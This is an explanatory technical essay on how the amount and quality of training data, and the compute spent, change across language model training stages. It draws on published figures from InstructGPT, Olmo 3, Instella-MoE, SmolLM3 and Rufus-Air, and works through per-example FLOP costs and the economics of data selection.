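# Data quantity and data quality across the stages of language model training

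## The stages of training and the claim about their data

A large language model is a program that predicts text one token at a time. A token is a word or a fragment of a word, roughly three quarters of an English word on average. Developers train the model in stages, each with a different kind of data. The first stage uses an enormous body of ordinary text. Later stages use much smaller collections, often ones that people have written or checked. This pattern has led to the common view that later stages need less data but that the data has to be better. Andrej Karpathy (2023) gave the best-known statement of this view in *State of GPT*, a talk at Microsoft's Build conference, while he was working at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT.

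### What each stage does

Pretraining is the first and largest stage. For example, a web page in the training data might explain why water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain. Software splits the page into tokens. At each position, the model uses the preceding tokens to assign a probability to every token that could come next. For GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, there were 50,257 candidates. Training then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Nobody has to label the data, because the page already contains the correct next tokens. The resulting base model can reproduce a great deal about pressure and altitude, but it continues documents and does not reliably answer questions. As Karpathy pointed out, it may respond to a question with more questions.

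In mid-training, the model still predicts the next token, but more of the text comes from sources such as textbook chapters, worked exercises, computer code, and questions with answers. In *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025) note that the term has no standard definition. Their working definition is any phase between pretraining and the later tuning whose data is more specialised but still includes general text. In one of their mixtures, code made up 20 percent and general web text the rest. They describe pretraining data as the largest set, mid-training data as smaller, and the final tuning data as the smallest. According to the survey *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025), developers often use this phase to reduce the size of each parameter update and to lengthen the texts the model can handle. The result is still a base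 model, usually a stronger one in the chosen subjects.

The stages after pretraining are called post-training. They normally begin with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model on questions paired with good answers. For example, someone might write the question "Why does water boil at a lower temperature on a mountain?" and a good answer to it. The model still learns to predict the next token, though usually only the answer's tokens count toward the loss. Karpathy stressed that the algorithm stays the same. Developers swap the dataset, which teaches the model to answer questions instead of continuing documents.

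Preference tuning starts from comparisons. The model produces two answers to the boiling question, and a person marks the clearer one as better. In the classic recipe these judgements train a separate reward model, which gives any answer a score r. For each pair, training minimises

−log σ(r(better) − r(worse))

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a loss of 0.69. If the better answer leads by two points, the loss falls to about 0.13. The reward model then serves as an automatic judge while the language model practises. Some later methods drop the separate judge and train the language model on the comparisons directly. Either way, the output is a model whose answers people tend to prefer.

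In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates its own training text. Suppose the prompt is a maths problem: water boils at 100 °C at sea level, and the boiling point falls by 1 °C for every 300 metres of altitude, so at what temperature does it boil at 2,400 metres? The model samples several attempts, or rollouts, and a grader gives each one a reward. The update then makes the tokens of well-rewarded attempts more likely and those of poorly rewarded attempts less likely. The grader may be the reward model from preference tuning, or a short program that checks whether the final answer is 92. Researchers call the second kind of reward verifiable. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a way to improve models on tasks such as maths and code, where an answer has to be correct. The developer supplies a problem and a way to check the answer,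 and nobody needs to write out a solution. This stage makes the model better at reaching answers that pass the check.

The boundaries between these stages are not sharp. The *Report of the 1st Workshop on Generative AI and Law* (2023) states that pretraining and fine-tuning are both just training, and that practitioners separate them by choice. Mid-training mixtures now often include question-and-answer text that developers would once have saved for SFT. A claim about "later stages" therefore depends partly on where the developer drew the lines, which is somewhat arbitrary.

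### The view in its 2023 form

In his talk, Karpathy described internet documents as "high-quantity/low-quality" and the prompts and answers for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) as "low-quantity/high-quality". The SFT data typically consisted of tens of thousands of examples from human contractors. He said pretraining took 99 percent of the computing work, while the later stages needed a few processors for hours or days.

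He gave no such label aloud to the reward model or RL stages, and described RL's data only as "a large collection of prompts". People often take from the talk that each stage uses less data of higher quality than the one before, which goes further than his spoken contrast between pretraining and SFT. The 2023 workshop report comes closer to that reading, describing models that train first on large, possibly lower-quality datasets and then progressively on smaller, more curated ones. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) restates the claim but leaves out quantity, describing pretraining as gaining most from diversity and SFT as more sensitive to quality.

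The 2023 picture comes from InstructGPT, the OpenAI project that turned GPT-3 into a model that follows instructions. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) then used three far smaller datasets.

| Stage | Distinct prompts | What training did with them |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | about 13,000 | 16 passes over the written answers |
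| Reward model | 33,000 | 4 to 9 ranked answers per prompt, giving 6 to 36 comparisons each |
| RL | 31,000 | about 256,000 sampled answers |

SFT used far less data than pretraining, but the amounts rose after that. The reward model used two and a half times as many prompts as SFT, and between 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons. RL used slightly fewer prompts than the reward model, but the model wrote about eight answers to each. Compute also rose, from 4.9 petaflop/s-days for SFT of the largest model to 60 for RL, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3 (one petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations a second for a day). The case behind the common view therefore supports the claim that later stages use much less data than pretraining, but contradicts the claim that each stage uses less than the one before.

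Ouyang and colleagues found that RL alone made the model worse on several public language tests, so they mixed updates on pretraining text into the RL stage, which reduced the decline.

### Three claims in one

The common view bundles together three statements that call for different evidence.

1. Later stages use less data.
2. Later stages need less data.
3. Later stages need better data.

Counting the data used at each stage shows whether later stages use less, but not whether they need less. Testing that requires training on increasing amounts of the same kind of data to find where more of it stops helping. Testing whether later stages need better data requires keeping the amount fixed, making the data worse in a known way, and comparing the damage between stages. Few experiments include all of these steps.

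The amount of data used at a training stage does not show how much that stage needed, because developers also respond to prices. In InstructGPT, a contractor had to write every SFT answer from scratch. The reward model needed only rankings of answers that the model had already produced, and judging is usually easier than writing. Karpathy gave the example of a haiku about paperclips, which most people would find easier to judge than to compose. The RL prompts came from OpenAI's customers and needed no human labels. The SFT dataset was the smallest, and its examples were the most expensive. Its size is equally consistent with SFT needing only 13,000 examples and with the team wanting 100,000 but being unable to justify the cost. Pretraining text is cheap per token, so a run over trillions of tokens does not show that the model needed them all.

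One comparison from the same project seems, at first, to show that a little good data beats a lot of ordinary data. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0. Human judges compared the resulting models with the one fine-tuned only on the 13,000 contractor examples. They preferred the FLAN model about 30 percent of the time and the T0 model about 27 percent.

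The datasets differed mostly in subject matter, though. The public collections lean towards tasks that a program can grade, such as classification and question answering. Those two made up about 18 percent of requests from OpenAI's customers, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57 percent. Both the contractor examples and the test resembled the customers' requests. The result is good evidence that relevant data works better than irrelevant data, but it doesn't show how well a million relevant examples would have done.

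The data a stage needs also depends on what the model learned in earlier stages. A strong form of this idea, the superficial alignment hypothesis, is that knowledge and abilities come almost entirely from pretraining and that tuning mainly selects a format and style. If this is right, a small SFT dataset is enough because the model has little left to learn. The same reasoning gives no grounds for expecting a small dataset to be enough when a later stage has to build a new ability.

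### What "quality" can mean

For pretraining text, quality usually means that a page is clean and informative. Developers approximate this with rules and classifiers. *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (Xu, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reviews several rule sets, including an established one that keeps documents of 50 to 100,000 words with an average word length of 3 to 10 characters. Such rules remove junk text but would keep a neatly typed page of nonsense. Classifiers that score educational value are better at judging whether a page is informative, but style also affects their decisions. Rewriting documents in the style of Wikipedia reversed one such classifier's decision on about 7 percent of them.

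An answer written for SFT has to be correct, and consistent with the other answers in format and policy. A well-written answer that wrongly attributes water's lower boiling point on mountains to cold air would still be bad data, because SFT raises the probability of whatever the answer contains.

The usefulness of an RL problem depends on how difficult it is for the model being trained. If every rollout gets the boiling problem right, or every rollout gets it wrong, they all earn the same reward, and a method that learns by comparing attempts at one problem learns nothing from them. Even a perfectly worded problem can therefore stop being useful within weeks as the model changes during training.

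The reward also has to be reliable. A program that looks for 92 is reliable as long as it does not reject "92 degrees" or reward a lucky guess. Rewards based on human preferences are harder to make reliable. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls preference data a proxy signal, used because nobody can write down exactly what people want from an answer. The proxy is noisy. InstructGPT's contractors, whom OpenAI picked with a screening test, agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time, and most comparisons got a label from only one of them.

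Xu and colleagues define an example as high-quality, at any stage, if using training budget on it improves the target objective, given the model's current state. This is probably the right idea, and it explains why one text can be good data for one model and useless for another. But if "high-quality" means "helps", then every stage does better with higher-quality data by definition. To test the common view that later stages need better data, a researcher has to measure quality separately from the outcome, for instance by planting a known share of wrong answers. Even then, no common scale exists for ranking a checker that errs once in a hundred times against a clean encyclopaedia article, so the comparison across stages has to be about the harm that a given defect does.

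### What "less" can mean

Quantity also lacks a common unit across the stages, though the units can be counted. Pretraining and mid-training data is counted in tokens, SFT data in examples, and RL data in prompts or in the rollouts that the model samples from them. An SFT example is a prompt with an answer, and it can run from a sentence to many pages. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) states that the field has no common language for connecting its data objects, feedback signals and budgets.

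When training repeats data, a token count can refer to either the tokens processed or the unique tokens. In *Loop the Loopies!* (2026), the first stage of training took four passes over about 570 billion unique tokens, or 2.28 trillion tokens in all. The next stage drew on a more selectively chosen pool of about 1.26 trillion tokens, which is less than the first stage processed but more than twice its unique text.

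There are more ways to count the data in an RL run. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026), a study of training models to use tools, reports 500 training steps, each with 256 prompts and five rollouts per prompt. That comes to 128,000 prompts, or three quarters of one pass over the available pool, and 640,000 rollouts. The training reused each rollout four times and updated the model 40,000 times.

Whether a comparison between training stages is fair can depend on the unit used to count data. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) set out to give SFT the same amount of data as an RL run on maths problems. Matching the number of problems the model could solve gave about 10,000 examples, while matching the number of correct rollouts gave 39,623. Matching all rollouts added 98,641 wrong attempts, for a total of about 138,000, nearly fourteen times the smallest count.

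## How much data and computing time each stage uses

A few developers now publish enough detail to check whether later stages use less data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, the largest with 32 billion parameters. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) describes a model from the chip maker AMD that has 16 billion parameters but uses only 2.8 billion of them for each token. *SmolLM3* (Hugging Face, 2025) covers a model with 3 billion parameters. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) covers only post-training, because the team at Amazon started from a base model that another developer had released.

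### Counts from four models

| Model | Pretraining | Mid-training | SFT | Preference tuning | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | 5.5 trillion tokens | 100 billion tokens in each of two parallel runs, then 100 billion with long documents | used | used | used |
| Instella-MoE | 7.1 trillion tokens | about 100 billion tokens in each of three runs, then about 214 billion with long documents | 2.9 million examples, two passes; then 512,000 selected examples | 150,000 pairs | 29,800 prompts, about 717,000 rollouts |
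| SmolLM3 | 11.2 trillion tokens | 100 billion tokens with longer texts, then 35 billion of worked reasoning, four passes | 1.8 billion tokens, four passes | used | none |
| Rufus-Air | another developer's | another developer's | 9.01 million examples (44.5 billion tokens), up to three passes | none; ready-made reward model | about 186,000 prompts in the first six of seven stages |

"Used" means that a stage took place but no count is given. Instella-MoE took most of its data for the later stages from collections that the Olmo team had published for the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, so its row also roughly indicates how much data that model used in those stages. The Olmo SFT collection alone supplied about 2.27 million of Instella-MoE's 2.9 million examples.

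The number of tokens drops steeply after pretraining. SmolLM3 processed about 240 billion tokens in mid-training, or 2 percent of its pretraining total, and about 8 billion in SFT, or 0.07 percent. The decline is less regular in Instella-MoE, where training on long documents came after the rest of mid-training and used about twice as many tokens as any one of the earlier mid-training runs.

These percentages depend a good deal on where developers draw the line between stages. In the last 1.1 trillion tokens of SmolLM3's pretraining, the developers raised the share of maths and code and added instruction and reasoning datasets. Another team might well have called that phase mid-training, which would raise SmolLM3's mid-training total from 240 billion tokens to about 1.3 trillion.

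Even within a single SFT set, the number of examples is a poor substitute for the number of tokens. Tool-use conversations make up 40 percent of Rufus-Air's examples but only 14 percent of the tokens that count toward the loss. The average tool-use conversation contributes about 1,100 such tokens, while the average record of an AI agent doing programming work contributes about 9,700. Of the 44.5 billion tokens in the set, 27 billion count toward the loss. The rest are context, such as users' questions and the output of tools.

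The size of an RL prompt set can differ even more from the amount of data a run uses. Rufus-Air's coding stage had 29,405 problems available. Each of the first 23 steps drew 128 problems and sampled 64 answers to each, and later steps drew 64 problems. The team kept the model from step 33. By that step, training had used at most 3,584 problems, about an eighth of the set, and the model had written about 229,000 answers to them.

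The stage that taught general tool use had only about 2,000 tasks, but the model made 3,072 attempts per step for 68 steps, or about 209,000 attempts. The attempts averaged roughly 15,000 tokens each, for a total of about 3 billion tokens, which is more than SmolLM3's entire SFT set.

### What has grown since InstructGPT

InstructGPT's SFT set had about 13,000 prompts. Instella-MoE's main set is over 200 times as large, and Rufus-Air's is nearly 700 times as large. Rufus-Air's set contains 44.5 billion tokens, about 15 percent of the amount used to pretrain GPT-3. Pretraining has grown too, but only 18- to 37-fold, from GPT-3's 300 billion tokens to between 5.5 and 11.2 trillion in the models above. SFT still uses far less data than pretraining; Rufus-Air's set, for example, is less than 1 percent of the size of Olmo 3's pretraining run. But the gap has narrowed, and describing SFT as tens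 of thousands of examples, which was accurate in 2022, is now out of date.

The obvious explanation for the growth is price, because language models now write most of the answers. Chang and colleagues commissioned no human annotation and instead combined 17 public datasets, several of which contain answers from other companies' models. Hugging Face had too few examples of written-out reasoning in some subjects, so it generated more with Qwen3-32B, an open model. The sets grew by a factor of hundreds when examples became cheap, as one would expect if cost had limited the size of InstructGPT's set.

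Price is probably not the only reason SFT datasets have grown. InstructGPT's SFT taught a model to answer requests. Today's SFT also has to teach long chains of reasoning, the format of tool calls, and work that runs over many turns, and teaching these additional skills may require more data.

A model may be trained on more SFT data than it needs. Chang and colleagues trained for three passes over their 9 million examples. The training loss kept falling, dropping visibly each time the data repeated, but scores on held-out tests flattened within the first pass. The team used a checkpoint from about 1.6 passes in, so nearly half of the SFT run added nothing to the final model.

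Preference data has not grown in the same way. InstructGPT's rankings gave between 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons, and Instella-MoE used 150,000 pairs. Instella-MoE's pairs needed no human judges because each one matches an answer from Qwen3-32B with one from a much weaker model in the same family, on the assumption that the stronger model's answer is better. Rufus-Air skipped preference data and used a reward model that another group had trained.

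The number of RL prompts has grown modestly, at least in these models. InstructGPT used 31,000, Instella-MoE 29,800 and Rufus-Air about 186,000. SFT datasets have grown much more, so Instella-MoE's post-training, unlike InstructGPT's, uses less data at each stage than at the one before. It used 2.9 million SFT examples, then 150,000 preference pairs, then 29,800 RL prompts. This pattern holds only when counting prompts, because the RL stage used 717,000 rollouts, nearly five times the number of preference pairs.

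Some newer methods do not fit into these columns. After RL, Instella-MoE went through on-policy distillation, in which the model generates its own answers and a teacher model scores every token. This method uses neither rewards for correct answers nor written answers to imitate. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report on an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes training separate specialist models with SFT and then RL. DeepSeek then used on-policy distillation in place of the mixed RL stage it had used for its previous model. The amount of "RL data" for such a model depends on whether the count includes the specialists' training and the distillation.

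### Olmo 3's computing time

The amount of data a stage uses is a poor guide to its computing time, because stages differ in how much computing they do per item. Ettinger and colleagues report how many processors (GPUs) each stage used and for how long. Multiplying the two gives GPU-days, where one GPU-day is one GPU running for a day.

| Stage of Olmo 3 32B | GPUs | Days | GPU-days | Relative to main pretraining |
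|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main pretraining | 512, then 1,024 | 9.5, then 35 | 40,700 | 100% |
| Mid-training | two runs of 512 | about 1.5 | 1,540 | 4% |
| Long documents | 1,024 | about 1 | 1,020 | 2.5% |
| SFT | four runs of 256 | 1.5 | 1,540 | 4% |
| RL extension | 224 | 21 | 4,700 | 12% |

The SFT row covers four runs with different learning rates, which control how far each update moves the parameters. A single run took 384 GPU-days, less than 1 percent of the pretraining figure. Preference tuning took even less computing time, at most about 48 GPU-days per run.

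RL is the exception to the decline. The team released a model after an RL run of about five days, then continued its best run for another three weeks to produce Olmo 3.1 Think. That extension took three times as much GPU time as all four SFT runs together, and more than mid-training and the long-document stage combined. It used 12 percent as much GPU time as pretraining, so RL's total share, including the first run, is higher.

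GPU-days measure how long hardware is occupied, not how much arithmetic it does. Olmo 3 32B trained at about 1,960 tokens per second on each GPU. At that speed, 5.5 trillion tokens should take about 32,500 GPU-days. The actual total was 40,700, partly because it includes time lost to crashes and restarts.

The difference is larger in RL because the model has to write its answers one token at a time, which keeps the processors less busy than training on finished text. *Thomson* (2026), a report on further training of existing models, estimates hardware utilisation at 85 percent for continued pretraining but 35 and 56 percent for its two RL stages. These estimates come from a smaller model, and the RL figures are uncertain by 16 to 19 percentage points. If the same ratios held for Olmo 3, the RL extension would have done about 5 to 8 percent as much arithmetic as pretraining, which would still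 be several times as much as an SFT run.

An RL total also depends on whether it includes the computing time used for grading. In the *Thomson* project, another 32 GPUs were used throughout each RL stage just to run the language model that graded the answers. A program that checks a final number against the right answer uses almost no computing time by comparison.

Token counts can be a poor guide to compute in pretraining as well. SmolLM3 processed twice as many pretraining tokens as Olmo 3 32B, but its pretraining took only 24 days on 384 GPUs, or about 9,200 GPU-days. This is mainly because SmolLM3 has a tenth of the parameters, so it needs far less computation per token.

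### RL's share at frontier developers

In 2023, Karpathy estimated that pretraining took 99 percent of the computing work in training. InstructGPT was close to that, with RL using 1.6 percent as much compute as GPT-3's pretraining. Olmo 3 used a much larger share of its compute after pretraining. The evidence is much weaker for the companies with the most capable models, which rarely disclose how they divide their compute.

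Cursor, which makes an AI programming tool, announced its model Composer 1.5 on 9 February 2026 (TestingCatalog, *Cursor launches Composer 1.5 with upgrades for complex tasks*, 2026). According to Digital Applied, a digital agency that wrote about the launch, Cursor scaled up RL twentyfold on the same pretrained model it had used for Composer 1, and post-training used more compute than the base model's pretraining. This is a second-hand account of a company's claim about itself, and the compute comparison covers all of post-training, not just RL.

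The successor, Composer 2.5, followed in May 2026. Cursor states in *Introducing Composer 2.5* that it started from Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, and added continued pretraining and RL. Creeta, in *Composer 2.5 hits near-frontier at 60 lower spend*, interprets Cursor's launch graphic as showing that about 85 percent of the total compute went into this additional training. If the remaining 15 percent is Moonshot's original training, Cursor used nearly six times as much compute as Moonshot did. But the 85 percent includes the continued pretraining, so it is only an upper limit on RL's share.

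Cursor's figures also reflect its unusual position, since it built on another developer's base model and could put nearly all of its own budget into later stages. A developer that pretrains a very large model from scratch would need an enormous RL run to reach the same ratio. Cursor is now training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute, and that model's split between stages may be quite different.

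Cursor is also using more RL data. It trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2. As the model improved, it began to solve most of its training problems, so the developers selected and generated harder ones during the run. Cursor gives only the multiple, so the number of tasks could still be small compared with an SFT dataset. Even so, RL needs new problems as the model improves, so its data requirement is not fixed at a small amount.

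Outside estimates do not settle the share either. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the training runs behind released models accounted for 9.6 percent of research and development compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3 percent at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax. Most of the rest went on experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. Z.ai and MiniMax are Chinese developers that had published their accounts before listing on the stock market.

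Those percentages cover pretraining and post-training together, with no separate figure for RL, but they show how much any stage-by-stage account leaves out. When a developer has a model write millions of SFT answers, the computing time spent writing them falls outside the final training run, so SFT appears to use less computing time than it did.

To convert arithmetic into dollars, Denain and Wu also had to assume what fraction of its peak speed the hardware reached. They used 15 to 35 percent for pretraining and SFT. For RL, their main text gives 5 to 20 percent and their appendix 1 to 10 percent, so an estimate of RL's arithmetic based on its cost could be off by several times. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* says that data on scaling RL are limited and that RL has probably become much more efficient since OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1 and o3. If so, a rise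 in RL's share of spending would understate how much more training the stage delivers.

One controlled experiment gives a reason to expect RL's share of compute to rise. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports varying when pretraining stops and RL begins, with the compute budget and model size held fixed. With a small budget, nearly all the compute should go to pretraining, because RL achieves little when it starts from a weak model. As the budget grows, further pretraining brings diminishing returns, and for a model with 20 million parameters, the best share for RL rose from 5 to 32 percent.

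That model is 1,600 times smaller than Olmo 3 32B, and the pattern was weaker in the study's larger models. In those models, extra RL barely changed the chance that at least one of 16 attempts would be right, and sometimes lowered it. The experiment makes a growing RL share plausible but does not show what share is best for a frontier model.

### Data falls faster than compute

Figures for frontier models are uncertain, but in the open models, data shrinks far more than compute between pretraining and RL. Olmo 3's pretraining run processed 5.5 trillion tokens. Rufus-Air's SFT set holds 44.5 billion, and its 121,161 reasoning prompts for RL contain about 25 million in total. The text that developers supply therefore shrinks by a factor of roughly 200,000 from pretraining to RL. Olmo 3's GPU time shrank by a factor of less than nine, and the amount of arithmetic by perhaps twenty after correcting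 for idle hardware. The comparison mixes two models, but the gap is too large for that to explain it.

Text that the model generates accounts for most of the gap. In one step of its reasoning stage, Rufus-Air trained on 4,096 answers of up to 30,000 tokens each. That is up to 123 million tokens, about five times the length of the entire prompt set.

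## What one example costs in compute, and how that affects selection

Training on a prompt in RL takes far more compute than the prompt's length suggests, because the model also has to write text in response. This affects how much effort a developer should put into choosing examples, and it partly explains why standards differ between stages.

### The cost of one example

The usual unit of training compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. When a model with N parameters processes or generates a token, each parameter is used in about one multiplication and one addition, so this forward pass takes about 2N FLOPs. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how a small change to each parameter would affect the loss. The backward pass takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass, so training takes about 6N FLOPs per token. For models like Instella-MoE, N counts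 only the active parameters, those used for a given token.

If training passes E times over a text of L tokens, the cost is

6 × N × L × E.

In RL, the model first writes G rollouts of about L tokens each, at 2N per token, and then trains on them at 6N per token. Each pass over one prompt therefore costs about

8 × N × G × L.

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* uses the same formulas. The 8 becomes 10 if the RL method also runs a frozen reference model over every rollout, as many methods do to limit how far the trained model drifts from it.

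For a model with 30 billion active parameters, the formulas give these costs:

| Example | Tokens trained on | FLOPs | Relative to the web page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web page of 1,000 tokens, one pass | 1,000 | 1.8 × 10¹⁴ | 1 |
| Worked solution of 10,000 tokens, three passes | 30,000 | 5.4 × 10¹⁵ | 30 |
| RL prompt with 8 rollouts of 10,000 tokens, one pass | 80,000 | 1.9 × 10¹⁶ | 107 |

Nearly all of the difference comes from the number of tokens. A token in RL takes only a third more compute than a token in pretraining, but this prompt produces 80 times as many tokens as the web page contains.

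The last row resembles a real run, the RL stage of Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter Phi-4-reasoning. According to Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale*, each step sampled 8 answers to each of 64 problems, at perhaps 10,000 tokens an answer. Each example took a lot of compute, but the stage lasted only 90 steps, so it used less than 0.01 percent as much compute as pretraining.

Repeated passes multiply the compute a prompt uses. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), scaling up RL meant running more epochs over the same prompts. Five passes over the prompt in the table would take 9.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs, as much as 533 web pages.

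The ratios vary a good deal between models. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* estimates that DeepSeek fine-tuned its reasoning model R1 on about 800,000 examples of perhaps 8,000 tokens, with two passes. On those figures, each example took as much compute as 16 web pages of 1,000 tokens. For RL, the estimate assumes answers averaging 4,000 tokens and takes its figure of 64 answers per question from DeepSeek's earlier work. Each question would then take as much compute as about 340 web pages, or about 85 if there were 16 answers per question.

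These formulas leave out attention, the operation that relates each token to the ones before it, which takes more compute per token as the text gets longer. *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (Yin and Rush, 2024) gives a fuller count for Llama 2 models with 4,096 tokens of context, which is 12 to 20 percent above 6N. The correction can be much larger for long rollouts. Epoch AI notes that attention in DeepSeek's design takes as much compute as the rest of the arithmetic once the context reaches about 5,000 tokens. Llama 3 70B reaches that point at around 50,000.

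RL's lower hardware utilisation further increases the GPU time it needs. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) explains that the speed at which the processor can fetch data from memory limits how fast a model can write long answers. Denain and Wu give utilisation ranges with logarithmic midpoints of about 23 percent for pretraining and SFT, and 10 or 3 percent for RL, depending on which of their two RL ranges applies. With those figures, the RL prompt in the table would take roughly 240 or 770 times as much GPU time as the web page, instead of 107.

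The 8N formula also assumes that the model trains on everything it samples, but many RL methods discard prompts whose rollouts all earn the same reward. *Divergent Paths* (2026) reports that sampling took 89 percent of the FLOPs for an agent with 8 billion parameters, and training took 11 percent. Sampling's share would have been 25 percent if the agent had trained on every token it processed while sampling. In the worked example, sampling alone takes 4.8 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs, as much as training on 27 web pages, and all of that compute is wasted if the method discards the prompt.

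### A simple model of selection

A simple model, offered here only as an illustration, shows how the cost of training affects selection. Suppose that training on one example costs k, inspecting one candidate costs s, and a fraction p of candidates pass. The developer has to inspect 1/p candidates to find one worth keeping, so each kept example costs

k + s/p.

With a fixed budget, selection means training on fewer examples. It pays only if the kept examples are worth more, on average, than unselected ones by a factor greater than

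(k + s/p) / k = 1 + s/(pk).

Suppose a 30-billion-parameter model processes 1,000 tokens to score each candidate and keeps one in ten. Scoring takes 6 × 10¹³ FLOPs per candidate, or 6 × 10¹⁴ per kept example.

- For the web page, k is 1.8 × 10¹⁴. The factor is 4.3, so the kept pages have to be more than four times as useful as the average page.
- For the RL prompt, k is 1.9 × 10¹⁶. The factor is 1.03, so an improvement of just over 3 percent is enough.

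The same inspection takes too much compute to be worthwhile in one case and adds very little to the total in the other. But the result depends on s as well as k. A classifier with 300 million parameters would score the web page with a hundredth of the compute, which brings the factor for pretraining down to 1.03 as well. When training on an example takes little compute, compute-intensive inspection isn't worthwhile, but it still makes sense to remove bad text with a small filter.

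Inspecting candidates can also take a lot of compute in RL, because reading a maths problem doesn't reliably show whether a particular model can solve it. Eight trial rollouts would take 4.8 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs per candidate. If half the candidates pass and the run makes a single pass over the prompts, inspection and training together take 1.5 times the compute of training alone. With five passes, the factor falls to 1.1, because the developer inspects the candidates once but trains on the selected prompts five times.

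Yin and Rush tested a similar trade-off in supervised fine-tuning. They trained more than 600 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on between 2.5 and 100 percent of a pool of instruction data, and counted the compute used to score every candidate as part of the budget. The simplest method matched words between a candidate and examples of the target task, which takes almost no compute. A second method used a small language model to compare the candidate with those examples. The two methods that needed the most compute used a 7-billion-parameter model. One measured how well that model predicted the candidate, which takes a forward pass. The other used gradients to estimate how training on the candidate would affect the target task, which takes about three times as much compute.

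When the model being trained had 7 or 13 billion parameters, the selection methods that needed little compute gave better results for the same total compute. The more compute-intensive methods chose better data, and the gradient method was consistently the best when the compute used for selection was not counted. But if the scoring model is as large as the trained one, computing gradients for every candidate example takes as much compute as training on all of them once.

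The compute-intensive selection methods first gave the best results when the trained model had 70 billion parameters. The scoring model still had 7 billion, so training took about ten times as much compute while scoring took the same amount. From curves fitted to these results, Yin and Rush estimate that prediction-based scoring is worth its compute once the trained model is about 5 times the size of the scoring model, and gradient-based scoring at about 10 times. This is good evidence for the mechanism, but it comes from a single stage of training and doesn't compare stages.

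Reusing the results of an inspection lowers s. In the same experiments, the gradient method broke even with a 7-billion-parameter model if the developer could spread the method's compute over ten target tasks, and it did better than break even at twenty. The same saving applies to a widely shared pretraining dataset, since one team scores the pages and many others train on them.

Having a person check an example, however, usually costs more than training on it. Denain and Wu's calculations use a GPU that performs at most 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs a second, at an assumed price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. At $2 an hour and 25 percent utilisation, training on the web page costs about 0.04 cents, and training on the worked solution about 1.2 cents. The RL prompt costs about 11 cents at 10 percent utilisation. If a person earns $30 an hour and checks one candidate a minute, each check costs 50 cents.

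Even for the RL prompt, a one-minute human check costs more than four times as much as one training pass. Checking prompts by hand makes more sense for long tasks. If each of the eight rollouts ran to a million tokens, a pass would cost about $11. If half the candidates passed, human checks would add $1 to that, or 9 percent.

The model assumes that the values of examples add up, although a tenth copy of a good problem is worth less than the first. It also assumes an unlimited supply of candidates, so it gives no guidance when a strict filter would leave too little text. And it treats a bad example only as wasted compute, when a problem with a wrong answer key could make the language model worse.

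### Where the cost explanation works

The amount of compute used on each RL prompt explains fairly well why developers choose prompts carefully. Each prompt uses a lot of compute, several passes over it multiply that amount, and all of it can be wasted if the prompt is the wrong difficulty. This explanation is stronger for longer tasks.

It works much less well for supervised fine-tuning on short answers, where each token takes the same 6N FLOPs as in pretraining. Training for three passes on a 500-token question and answer takes 2.7 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs, about one and a half times as much as the web page. For the 30-billion-parameter model, a set of 13,000 such examples, about the size of InstructGPT's, would take around four GPU-hours, or about $8 of computing time. If a contractor needed ten minutes to write each answer at $30 an hour, the writing would cost $65,000.

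Labelling costs may explain why such an SFT set is small, but its high standard probably has more to do with each example's influence on the model's behaviour, which a FLOP count does not measure. Saving compute cannot explain either the size or the standard. Olmo 3's pretraining run used as much text as about 5.5 billion web pages of 1,000 tokens each, and most of those pages look nothing like an answer to a user. The SFT set contains only thousands of examples, all in the form the model will use with its users. If many of the answers open with flattery, the model is likely to do so too.

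Fine-tuning on long reasoning falls between these cases. Training on the worked solution in the table takes 30 times as much compute as training on a web page, so careful selection saves more. If a model writes the solution, generating it can also take substantial compute. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) counts this as 2 × R × N × L, where R is the number of attempts needed to get a correct answer, N is the number of parameters in the model, and L is the length of the solution in tokens. If a 30-billion-parameter model solves a problem once in ten attempts, finding one correct solution of 10,000 tokens takes 6 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs on average, slightly more than training on it three times. For a problem that the model solves once in a hundred attempts, the search would use about eleven times as much compute as those three passes. A developer who has spent that much compute on a correct solution has good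 reason to reuse it.

Even where the explanation works, it accounts only for how many examples a developer has enough compute to train on. A budget of 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOPs is enough for one pass over about 10.7 million of the web pages or 100,000 of the RL prompts. That does not show whether another 100,000 prompts would have helped.

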